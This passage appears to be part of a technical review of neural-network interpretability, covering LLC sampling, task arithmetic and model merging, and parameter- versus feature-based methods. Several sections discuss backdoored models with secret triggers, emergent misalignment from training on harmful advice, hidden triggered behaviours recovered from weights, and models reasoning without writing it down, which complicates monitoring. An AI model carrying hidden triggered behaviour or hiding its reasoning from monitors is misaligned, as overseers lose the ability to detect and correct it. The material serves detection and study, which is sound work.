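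The gain Fisher is specific to each component, but its correlation of 0.97 with the effect of ablation is less surprising than it seems, because both measure what happens when the same output is changed. Ablation sets the output to zero, while the gain Fisher measures the effect of a slight change. The correlation shows that the effect of the small change predicts the effect of the large one well, which is useful, but it isn't independent evidence that the shape of the loss reveals a component's role.

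The large-temperature count was a poor guide to the components that mattered most, those in the circuit. Its changes had a correlation of only 0.09 with ablation effects for those components, compared with 0.47 for components outside the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that as a circuit component becomes more important, the curvature grows along directions that were already steep. This raises the trace but not the count, as in the example with three directions.

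### Heads that back each other up

Geometry measured one component at a time can also miss what a group does together. Suppose a network's output is

f = a + b − ab

and training has set both a and b to 1, so that f = 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. With the other held at 1, each weight has no effect at all, so its own ablation effect and its own refined coefficient are both zero.

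The eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer behaved somewhat like this. At step 32,000, ablating all eight together lowered the score for the correct bracket, relative to an incorrect one, by 2.80, while the effects of ablating each head separately added up to only 0.078. Over training, changes in the sum of the eight Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of the separate ablation effects, but at only 0.03 with changes in the joint effect. These two correlations use different measures of the effect. When both use the bracket score, the correlation with the separate effects is 0.22, so the contrast is smaller but remains.

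Moving all eight heads' weights together didn't reveal the size of their joint effect either. The group's LLC estimate in the final model was 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates. The theory predicts a shortfall when heads constrain some of the same directions, but ablating the heads together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Measures of how pairs of components interact did slightly better. Their median correlation with the joint effects of ablation was about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs.

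### How far does the sampler move the weights?

Ji and colleagues kept their samples inside a region where the model's predictions hardly changed, with a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats. The standard LLC sampler has no such limit. With a step size of 10⁻⁵, its random noise alone moves a typical weight by about 0.04 after 160 steps, which is about three times the typical size of a weight in Pythia-1B.

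Samples should spread out in directions that don't affect the loss, so a large movement isn't necessarily a fault, but here the predictions changed too. With the standard settings of a widely shared implementation, none of the 48 sampling runs ended inside the region, and the median KL divergence was 1.56 nats. The gradient steps also fine-tuned the model on the small set of bracket strings, so its loss often fell below that of the trained model. The resulting LLC estimates were negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases tested, although a true LLC can't be negative.

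In an earlier set of runs with a much weaker gradient term, the average loss of the full model rose from 1.38 to 10.56. Guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so the sampled models did barely better than uniform guessing.

A stronger pull towards the trained weights could keep the samples in the region, but Ji and colleagues found that it would have to be about 7,000 times the standard strength. A pull that strong would overwhelm the gradient, so the samples would reflect the pull rather than the shape of the loss. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend discarding samples outside the region instead of tuning the sampler.

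For large models, a standard estimate may therefore describe how the loss behaves far from the trained weights. Across training, the estimates from Ji and colleagues' wide-ranging runs correlated with the quartic coefficient (0.50) but not with the Fisher trace (−0.07). Such estimates are not good estimates of the LLC, but they have some use, because they also tracked how well the researchers could read the distance to the last unmatched bracket from the model's activations. None of the local measures did.

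Urdshals and colleagues found a link between LLC estimates and compression, but it doesn't settle the question because coarse rounding may also move the weights a long way. Ji and colleagues tested one model on one artificial task and didn't repeat the earlier studies with their original settings. The same settings might keep samples much closer to the trained weights in a model with three million parameters.

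Wang and colleagues, who use singular learning theory, had already acknowledged some of these difficulties in 2024. They wrote that they couldn't guarantee the accuracy of their LLC estimates in transformers, and that they usually made them at points that were unlikely to be true minima. They trusted the order of the heads' LLCs more than the values. Their grouping of heads doesn't depend on the exact LLCs, because they confirmed it with attention patterns and ablations. The same is true of the induction circuit that Baker and colleagues recovered. Even if the sampler moved too far in those studies, the results would still show that heads with different jobs respond differently to large disturbances of their weights.

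## What does the change in weights during fine-tuning show?

Fine-tuning trains an existing network further, usually on a narrower set of examples. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones leaves only what the extra training changed:

τ = θ_after − θ_before

Researchers call τ a task vector. Comparing the weights of two separately trained networks requires aligning their neurons first, but a fine-tuned network normally keeps its neurons in their original order, so subtracting the original weights is enough.

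### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced task vectors as a way to change a model's behaviour without further training. They set the weights to

θ_new = θ_before + λτ

and chose λ using held-out data. Setting λ to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights the opposite way.

They fine-tuned CLIP on eight image tasks, such as recognising cars and traffic signs. They then subtracted each task vector from the original model, using ImageNet, a general image-recognition test, to check for side effects. These are the average results for the largest version:

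| Change to the original model | Accuracy on the target task | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Subtracting the task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Adding a random vector of the same size | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Training to raise the loss on the task | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random vector only slightly reduced performance on the target task, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. In the language model GPT-2 Large, subtracting a task vector learned from toxic comments reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

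Adding task vectors combines skills. With two of the CLIP vectors, the model kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models on average, and with all eight it reached 91.2%. Task vectors also support analogies. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without labelled examples from Yelp, Ilharco and colleagues used

τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

where the last two vectors came from training on unlabelled reviews. For a small model, this raised accuracy from 88.6% with the Amazon sentiment training alone to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% for training on labelled Yelp reviews. For a large one, the gain was only 0.1 points.

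### Why the changes add up

One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the output is almost a linear function of them:

f(x; θ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ) + τ · ∇f(x; θ)

If a network's output were exactly linear in its weights, the effects of two task vectors would add. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested this by replacing CLIP with its linear approximation and using the same task vectors. In one version of CLIP, adding all eight vectors raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4% in the real network, but only to 57.1% in the approximation, so the nonlinear part of the network contributes a lot to the gain.

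"Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space" argues that task arithmetic depends on weight disentanglement rather than linearity in the weights. Weight disentanglement means that each task vector changes the output only on inputs from its own task. Neither property implies the other. Suppose that x₂ is always 0 in task A and x₁ is always 0 in task B. The output a³x₁ + b³x₂ is not linear in the weights, but changing a affects only task A and changing b affects only task B, so the two changes can be combined without interference. The output c(x₁ + x₂) is linear in c, but if task A requires raising c by 1 and task B requires lowering it by 1, the two task vectors cancel.

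Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that CLIP was well disentangled near its pretrained weights and less so when they added more than the full task vectors. A randomly initialised network was not disentangled, so the property comes from pretraining. Fine-tuning the linear approximation increased disentanglement and raised the combined model's accuracy to 76.5%. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) builds on this by using K-FAC to discourage each task vector from affecting other tasks, without needing those tasks' data.

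As Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note, weight disentanglement is mathematically equivalent to successful task arithmetic, so it describes the success precisely but does not explain why pretraining produces it. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) still describes the reasons for merging's success as poorly understood.

### When merging fails

Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks were nearly orthogonal and suggested that this limits interference. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes vector addition as relying critically on near-orthogonality. But even random vectors are nearly orthogonal in a space with millions of dimensions, and orthogonal changes can still interact. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, with both weights at 1, raising either weight by 1 changes the output from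 x to 2x. Raising both gives 4x, rather than the 3x we would get if the effects added.

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, tested five merging methods on models fine-tuned for eight language tasks. When they averaged eight versions of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.5% on a sentiment task but from 78.9% to 19.7% on WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to. WNLI has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and the loss of a skill does not fully explain the merged model's lower score.

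The size of the loss depended mainly on the task and little on the merging method. Measures of conflict between the weights, such as how often the entries of two task vectors had opposite signs, barely correlated with these failures, while differences between the models' activations correlated strongly. Comparing task vectors entry by entry is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will merge well.

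Interference also depends on the number of task vectors. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a measure of interference in the outputs rose from 0.003 with two vectors to 0.198 with four and 0.821 with six. Even this measure did not reliably predict lost performance, with a correlation of 0.39 across 27 settings.

Publicly available fine-tuned models were often trained for overlapping or conflicting purposes, and merging them brings little benefit. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged up to 12 fine-tuned versions of each of four language models and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Of six merging methods, only simple addition of task vectors reliably improved on the original model, and the average gain was usually less than 1%.

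### Changes with only one direction

Low-rank adapters make the change in weights much simpler. The original matrix W stays fixed, and training learns only an addition BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. In the simplest case, the adapter has rank one and changes the layer's output by

ΔWx = b(a · x)

Like a subcomponent in parameter decomposition, the adapter reads from one direction, a, and writes to another, b. Its meaning still depends on the rest of the network, because earlier layers determine when a · x is large and later layers determine what effect b has.

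In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed that training a single rank-one adapter on harmful advice is enough to cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour. All the new behaviour then starts from one direction added in one layer, which is far easier to study than a change to every weight. But the adapter's two vectors alone don't explain why the later layers turn that addition into broad misbehaviour.

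Researchers can also look for a direction by comparing two fine-tuned models. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtract one task vector from the other. The subtraction cancels changes that both copies share, such as learning the format of the training examples. Adding the resulting direction to the model's weights, or subtracting it, changed behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and often generalised further than adding a direction to the activations. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, use differences between models trained on contrasting styles to control how strongly a model writes in a given style.

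Successful steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but different mechanisms could produce the same result. Suppose a change in the weights makes a model refuse more harmful requests. The change might have improved the model's detection of harm, or it might have made the model more likely to refuse any request. Testing the model on harmless requests would help distinguish these possibilities, and tracing the effects of the change through later layers would show more about how it works.

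Directions that improve performance on a task may also be easy to find. Gan and Isola, in *Neural Thickets*, report that models specialised for many different tasks fill a substantial part of the space around the weights of large, well-pretrained models. If so, many unrelated directions could improve performance on the same task, and finding one would be weak evidence of how the original model performs it.

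### Finding out what fine-tuning taught

Companies often publish a model's weights without its training data. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for newly learned behaviour by taking the singular value decomposition of the change in each matrix that writes to the residual stream. They keep the 20 main output directions for each matrix, or 40 per layer. While the model processes ordinary text, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They then flag any later input that produces a similarity outside these ranges.

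False alarms become rarer as the ranges widen. After n ordinary inputs, the chance that the next one sets a new high or low on a given direction is about 2/n. With t directions, the chance that the next input causes a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this upper bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

They tested the method on backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine types of backdoored model, it flagged at least 93% of responses to inputs with the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary text. Subtracting the original weights made the method more reliable. When it was applied to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models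 and close to chance for others.

For models trained to forget a subject, the method flagged 36% to 95% of responses about that subject. Changing activations along these directions could also bring back some of the suppressed knowledge, which suggests that the training had not fully erased it.

Zhong and Raghunathan also examined three widely used chat models. They ran each model on a million conversations, collected the conversations with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction, and had a language model summarise what these had in common. Qwen had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, while Llama had two and OLMo had one. On 50 prompts where emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen therefore had the most emoji directions and used emoji most often, but the number of directions didn't predict the large difference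 between OLMo and Llama.

A topic may have been in the training data even if the method finds no direction for it. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the OLMo fine-tuning data that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, but none of the summaries mentioned politics. They suggest that training on a topic may not change a model's behaviour much. The method also depends on data. The directions come from the weights alone, but people can interpret them only through conversations that show the behaviour.

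### Do different networks share the same directions?

If many fine-tuned models change in similar directions, a few directions might describe all of these changes. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that networks with the same architecture converge on a shared low-dimensional subspace regardless of their task or starting weights. They combine the weight matrices of many models, find the directions that account for most of the variation in each layer, and rebuild each model using only those directions.

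Kaushik and colleagues found that 16 or fewer directions per layer contained most of the information in 500 low-rank adapters trained on different tasks. They also derived a 16-dimensional subspace from about 500 vision transformers and used it to rebuild five models outside that collection. Rebuilding the models lowered their average accuracy only from 91.3% to 87.8%.

Much of this could be because all 500 adapters start from the same model, Mistral-7B. The gradient for a weight matrix depends on the activations entering it. At the start of fine-tuning, the model produces the same activations for the same text whatever the task, so the first weight changes tend to act on similar input directions even when the tasks differ.

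The problem is more direct for complete weight matrices. If 500 models each add a different small change to the same matrix W₀, they will all share the main directions of W₀, even if the changes have nothing in common. The method subtracts an average for each feature before looking for shared directions, but this doesn't remove W₀. The 50 LLaMA models in the study are fine-tuned versions of one base model, and the unfiltered collection of vision transformers probably includes many that share a base model.

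Networks trained from scratch provide a better test because similarities between them are harder to attribute to shared starting weights. When Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt nine image classifiers trained independently on different datasets, average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.9%. Some convergence is plausible, since image networks often learn similar edge detectors in their first layer. But nine models are few, and this collection scored very low on the paper's own measure of suitability for the method.

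Reordering the neurons in each network would be a useful check, because it should disrupt a small subspace that depends on matching coordinates. If the rebuilt networks worked just as well, the subspace might be large enough to fit almost any weights.

Kaushik and colleagues present their theory as motivation rather than proof. The theory shows when one can estimate a shared subspace reliably, but it does not show that a low-dimensional one exists. Its link to weights holds in an idealised setting that resembles fine-tuning from the same model.

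Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, found evidence of a weaker kind of similarity among eleven GPT-2-style models that differed in size, language and training text. The models showed similar trends from layer to layer in the size of their weights and in how strongly a few singular values dominated. These measurements don't depend on the order of the neurons, but networks can share them while using completely different directions.

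### Models that read weights

Researchers can train one network to predict another's properties from its weights, instead of interpreting the weights themselves. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) replaced a third of a small image classifier's weights with random ones and retrained 60,000 copies, each to distinguish one of 1,000 image classes from all the others. A transformer with 400 million parameters then had to identify each copy's class from the retrained weights.

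At first, the correct class was among the transformer's top ten predictions 47% of the time. Atkinson then added equivalent copies of the classifiers, with their neurons reordered, to the training data. After that, the transformer's top prediction was correct 71.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Han and colleagues describe other designs that build this symmetry into the model that reads the weights, for example by treating the input network as a graph.

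To find out what the transformer had learned, Atkinson shuffled the neurons in some classifiers without moving the matching weights. This destroyed the classifiers' function but left the overall statistics of their weights largely intact. The transformer's accuracy fell, but it was still much better than chance after one layer was shuffled. Its predictions therefore relied partly on traces of training that remained even when the classifier no longer worked, so a correct prediction can reveal what a network was trained to do without explaining how the network does it.

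Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a model to describe its own fine-tuning. They created 4,760 rank-one adapters, each of which made a language model bring up a particular topic only when the prompt began with a secret three-digit code. They used 4,660 of these to train a second adapter that answers the question "What topic were you trained on?", and tested it on the other 100. With the second adapter, Qwen3-4B's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without it.

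The skill was narrow. An adapter trained to name hidden topics scored only 1.25 when asked to summarise news stories used in fine-tuning. An adapter trained to report the secret code instead of the topic got none of the 100 test cases right in any of the five models Goel and colleagues tried.

Reporting a topic may require only partly activating the hidden behaviour, while finding the code may require working backwards through the mechanism that detects it. It is also unclear whether the second adapter mainly interprets the changed weights or the activations they produce. The adapter can therefore give an accurate warning about what a model has learned, but its answer doesn't identify the mechanism or the inputs that activate it.

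## How do parameter-based methods compare with feature-based methods?

Most interpretability research uses feature-based methods, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders, which look for meaningful directions in a network's activations. The main argument for starting from the weights instead is that the directions that best describe the activations may not be the ones the network uses.

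### Patterns in the data or parts of the model

A network computes its activations from its inputs, so the activations preserve many patterns in the inputs, including some that don't affect the output. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but it processes each number separately. The curve will still appear in the activations, and a researcher could mistake it for something the network has learned.

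Even when the network does use some information, the activations may not show in what form. Suppose one layer represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Each activation vector is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, and all four directions are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE with four entries can rebuild these vectors perfectly in two ways:

| Entries in the SAE | Entries active per object | Sum of their strengths |
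|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, square, circle | 2 | 2 |
| Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | 1 | 1.41 |

SAE training favours few active entries or a small sum of strengths, and combined entries such as "red square" do better on both measures than separate entries for colour and shape. Whether the combined entries match the features the network uses depends on its later layers. One network might use the colour to choose one word and the shape to choose another, so that "red" and "square" are separate features. A second network might have a neuron that computes ReLU(red + square − 1), which is 1 for a red square and 0 for the other three objects. The first-layer activations are the same in both networks, so we can distinguish the networks by the next layer's weights but not by an SAE trained on those activations.

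SAEs don't always learn combinations. If three colours and three shapes were active together, an SAE would need nine entries to describe every pairing as a combination, but only six to describe the colours and shapes separately. It would then learn the separate entries, but again because they give a shorter description of the activations, regardless of how the later layers used them.

Supporters of activation-based methods reply that a description can be useful even if it divides the information differently from how the network does. Someone who finds a "red square" entry has learned something about what the layer represents, and can add the effects of "red square" and "red circle" to get the effect of red. But this reply applies equally well to single neurons, because their activations also contain all the information, and the difficult part is finding the right way to combine them.

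A second reply is that interventions can show which features matter. They can show that the network does not use the curve, since moving the activations off it would not disturb the calculation. They are less useful for choosing between two similar sets of directions, because intervening on a direction that largely overlaps with the one the network uses will have a similar effect on the output.

Transcoders partly answer the objection because they are trained to predict a layer's output from its input. But if a layer only rotates its inputs, and those inputs lie on a curve, a transcoder could assign a different feature to each short piece of the curve, even though the layer applies the same rotation to every piece.

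These examples show that the activations of a single layer aren't enough to determine which features a network uses. They don't show how often SAEs go wrong in practice, which has to be measured by experiment.

### Weights without inputs

Studying only the weights is also not enough, because whether a layer is harmless or dangerous can depend on what its inputs represent. The same weights could sort spam from ordinary email in one system and decide which patients get treatment in another, and we couldn't tell which from the weights alone.

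In practice, the main parameter-based methods all use data. Parameter decomposition tests which parts of the weights matter on each piece of text, K-FAC averages activations and gradients over millions of tokens, and susceptibilities compare losses on different tokens. Researchers also use data to name the parts. Bushnaq and colleagues labelled their VPD subcomponents by giving a language model up to 30 passages in which each one was important, along with statistics about the tokens. Researchers label SAE features in much the same way, and both kinds of label can be wrong for the same reasons. For example, two of the VPD query subcomponents mostly respond to tokens just after the start of a text, but their automatic labels left this out.

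An SAE is trained to reconstruct a network's activations, so it is rewarded for representing any pattern that accounts for much of their variation, even if the pattern never affects the network's output. VPD is trained to preserve the output, so it is not rewarded for creating a part for such a pattern.

A transcoder can also perform calculations that the layer it replaces could not, because it is usually much wider and often has a different nonlinear function. In contrast, any subset of VPD's parts is a set of weights for the original architecture, which rules out some false explanations. It doesn't rule out all of them, because a network's weights can still be split in misleading ways.

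### VPD against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD directly with transcoders on their 67-million-parameter language model. They developed VPD and trained the transcoders themselves, so an independent replication would be valuable.

They compared VPD with per-layer transcoders, which each replace one MLP layer, and cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active parts. A fair count is difficult because VPD splits two matrices in each MLP layer and one cross-layer feature can affect several layers, so they counted in three ways: active parts per matrix or transcoder, active parts per reconstructed layer, and total parameters in the active parts. By all three counts, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did at the same sparsity.

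This result depended on training the transcoders in the usual way, layer by layer. To match VPD's objective, Bushnaq and colleagues also trained new transcoders on the model's final predictions, under three conditions. In the first, they replaced all the layers and let the errors of each transcoder affect the next one's input. In the second, they also replaced all the layers, but each transcoder received the input that the original model would have given it. In the third, they replaced only one layer at a time. These are the rises in loss for per-layer transcoders:

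| Training condition | Tested under the same condition | Tested under a different condition |
|---|---|---|
| Errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 (original inputs) |
| Original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 (errors passed on) |
| One layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four layers replaced) |

VPD raised the loss by about 0.32 to 0.42 under all three conditions. It no longer had an overall advantage, because the best transcoders did better under the condition they were trained for. For example, a transcoder with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by only 0.23 when given the original inputs.

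A transcoder that works under only one condition is a poor explanation of the original layer. If it works only when the errors of earlier transcoders are present, it has partly learned to correct those errors, which don't exist in the original model. VPD's consistent results across the three conditions are evidence in its favour, although its training may explain some of the difference. VPD is trained on many partial removals, including some that resemble each of the three conditions, while each transcoder was trained under just one. Training a transcoder under a mixture of conditions would be a useful test.

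Bushnaq and colleagues used an odd-one-out test to compare how easy VPD's subcomponents and transcoders are to interpret. The subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than those trained on the final predictions. But VPD scored this well only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. They justify the cutoff by pointing out that such small importances barely affect how well the decomposition reproduces the model. In a similar test that Cao and colleagues ran on Qwen-3-8B, a much larger model, VPD did hardly better than chance.

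### Feature splitting

When an SAE or transcoder gets a larger dictionary, it often replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones. This is called feature splitting. A feature for punctuation might become separate features for commas in lists, commas in addresses and so on. In the extreme case, a transcoder could have one feature for every training example, which would make it a lookup table.

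VPD should resist feature splitting, because narrow copies of one operation violate its requirement that unneeded parts be harmless in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the number of subcomponents available to VPD eightfold, from half to four times the original number. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them throughout, and the sparsity and quality of the decomposition hardly changed. (This count uses a different threshold from the one that gave 9,972 for the main decomposition.) When they enlarged the transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number in use grew almost in proportion.

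The extra features in the larger transcoders could have captured new things, so Bushnaq and colleagues looked for features in the large versions that wrote in similar directions to those in the small ones. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of features had more than one close match in the large version, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents for VPD. This comparison favors VPD because separate VPD runs find rather different directions, so many subcomponents may have had no close match at all, let alone several. The steady number of subcomponents is better evidence that VPD avoids splitting, but it doesn't show that the runs found the same subcomponents or the right ones.

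### Results from larger models

Feature-based methods have been applied to much larger models than parameter decomposition has, and they can explain some behaviour that depends on attention. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions, all correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

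The researchers traced this to an interaction between features for harm at earlier positions and a refusal feature at the position doing the attending, which reduced attention to the correct answer. Suppressing that one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, which is strong evidence that the feature matters in a model that people used in practice. VPD instead splits the query and key weights themselves, so it can show that several heads share an operation, but researchers have done this only in small models.

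SAEs also have serious known failures. Their reconstructions leave out part of the activations, and different designs can give different results for the same model. *Projecting Assumptions* argues that every type of SAE has built-in assumptions about how networks represent concepts, so changing the type can reveal new concepts or hide existing ones. Like VPD's attribution graphs, graphs that trace influence between features aren't complete algorithms.

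Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely, partly for practical reasons. Google DeepMind's team had already published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks when it announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, that it was turning from ambitious reverse engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable components, but now gives more attention to detecting misbehaviour and finding its causes.

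One reason for Anthropic's change is that newer models can reason more without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which makes it riskier to rely on its written reasoning. Monitoring the model's internal state means looking at activations, because the weights are the same whether the model is behaving well or badly. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal states into readable text.

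The directions to monitor can still come from the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan's method for detecting backdoors finds directions in the weight changes from fine-tuning, then checks the activations on each new input against them. The division between the two families is therefore less sharp than a table makes it look:

| | Parameter-based methods | Feature-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Part of a weight matrix, or a direction in parameter space | Direction, or group of directions, in the activations |
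| Attention layers | VPD splits attention weights across heads | Most transcoders cover only MLP layers, but features can help explain attention scores |
| Largest models | Attention and MLP weights of GPT-2 small for a full decomposition; about seven billion parameters for curvature edits | Large commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Cost | VPD runs the whole model repeatedly and searches for damaging masks | Layer-by-layer training needs only the activations around one layer |
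| Editing | Lasting changes to the weights | Usually temporary changes to the activations |
| Monitoring | Can supply directions to watch | Can track features while the model runs |

Neurons are a third choice of unit. They are part of the original network, so using them requires no trained dictionary and introduces no reconstruction error. Researchers have usually considered them too hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons in gated MLP layers are more usable than researchers have assumed. They find that these neurons are sparse, that people can describe them concisely, and that the descriptions can predict when the neurons will be active.

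Tigges and colleagues study the small circuits through which a neuron acts and group them into "modes". One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Some neurons have only one mode, but even a neuron with several meanings can be understood once we know which circuit is active. If this holds widely, researchers may have less need to replace neurons with learned parts, whether parameter-based or feature-based.

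### Curves in the activations

SAEs represent a concept as a straight direction, but many concepts seem to have curved representations. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, published in May 2026, collects examples from many studies. In language models, days of the week and months form loops, and historical years lie along a smooth curve. In image models, colours lie on surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness. Researchers call such curves and surfaces manifolds.

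Goodfire's researchers tested whether a network uses a curve of this kind. They trained a small model on images of a car in a valley to predict the next image from the current state and a push to the left or right. The activations for different car positions formed a curve. When they moved the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another place.

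The intervention is much better evidence than the curve. Images of a car in neighbouring positions are similar, so even an untrained network would probably give them similar activations and produce a curve. The similarity between images would not explain why moving along the curve changes the prediction in the right way.

An SAE can break a curve into pieces that seem unrelated. In a language model, Goodfire's researchers found a curve that arranges words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore", with "door" near one end and "wire" at the other. They list 23 SAE features that help reconstruct it. Their automatic labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation" and Norwegian names. Someone reading the labels one at a time would be unlikely to guess that the features were related to rhyme.

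The information isn't necessarily lost, however. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports an experiment with artificial data containing spheres, rings and other shapes, in which groups of features could represent a whole shape even though no single feature could. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), an SAE can use a compact group of features that covers the whole shape, or many features that each cover a small region. It is harder to find out which features belong together.

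An SAE with a larger dictionary can also reduce its error by covering the same curve in finer pieces, without capturing another concept. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) adapts a theoretical model to study how such structures affect the gains from extra features. *The Geometric Wall* argues that curvature also explains why SAEs reconstruct some layers much better than others.

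### A circle that the calculation doesn't use

A clear curve in the activations can still mislead us about the algorithm. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The months form a circle in its activations, so one might guess that the model moves halfway round that circle, as on a 12-hour clock.

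Feucht and colleagues found that, to work out which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It adds the same way in other tasks. The features it uses to add repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic, rather than every 12. A feature that repeats every 10 numbers, for example, can show that the sum ends in 4, but something else has to distinguish 14 from 4.

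The circle of months is a real example of an unused curve, since it exists in the model but the model adds without using it. But the calculation does depend on another kind of curved structure. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes the mechanism as a general addition module that works on circular representations of numbers. *The Shape of Addition* also finds curved structure when language models add several numbers. It attributes some wrong answers to noise that pushes a gradually varying "carry" value past the point where it should change a digit.

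The weights must explain how such shapes arise, but they don't explain why training produced them. A language model receives "August" and "September" as arbitrary token numbers, so any closeness between their activations has to come from the embedding and later weights. Goodfire attributes the circle of months to the training data, where neighbouring months tend to appear in similar contexts. A model that has to predict text with a limited number of parameters therefore benefits from representing them similarly. In the modular addition network too, the task explains why circles are useful, but only the weights show which frequencies the network uses.

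### What each approach needs from the other

Goodfire compares studying computation without representation to trying to work out how a laptop sorts a list without knowing what bits are. Studying representation without computation is just as much of a problem, as the circle of months shows. Some recent methods avoid both problems by combining activations with information about what later layers do.

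Researchers use the Jacobian lens to find concepts in the middle layers of a model. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. The lens averages these derivatives over many positions in text, rather than training a dictionary to rebuild the activations, so its readings depend on the model's later computation. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version, which calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster of similar activations and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. This version identified intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

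Connections can also help researchers choose among features they have already found. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. Two features with equally clear labels may therefore differ in how useful they are for control. Features can also help researchers analyse parameters. In bilinear layers, the eigenvector method needs SAE features to supply its output directions. Cao and colleagues' method trains features and parts of the weights together.

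Parameter-based methods have an advantage in studying training, because each training step is a small change to the parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest writing each step as a combination of changes to known subcomponents, plus any new direction that those subcomponents don't cover. This could show whether a batch of examples mainly strengthens an existing mechanism or starts to build a new one. They also suggest decomposing only the change in weights from fine-tuning. An SAE trained on activations can show some effects of these changes, but only on the inputs that researchers choose to run. Researchers would still need to run inputs to find out what the new or altered subcomponents do.
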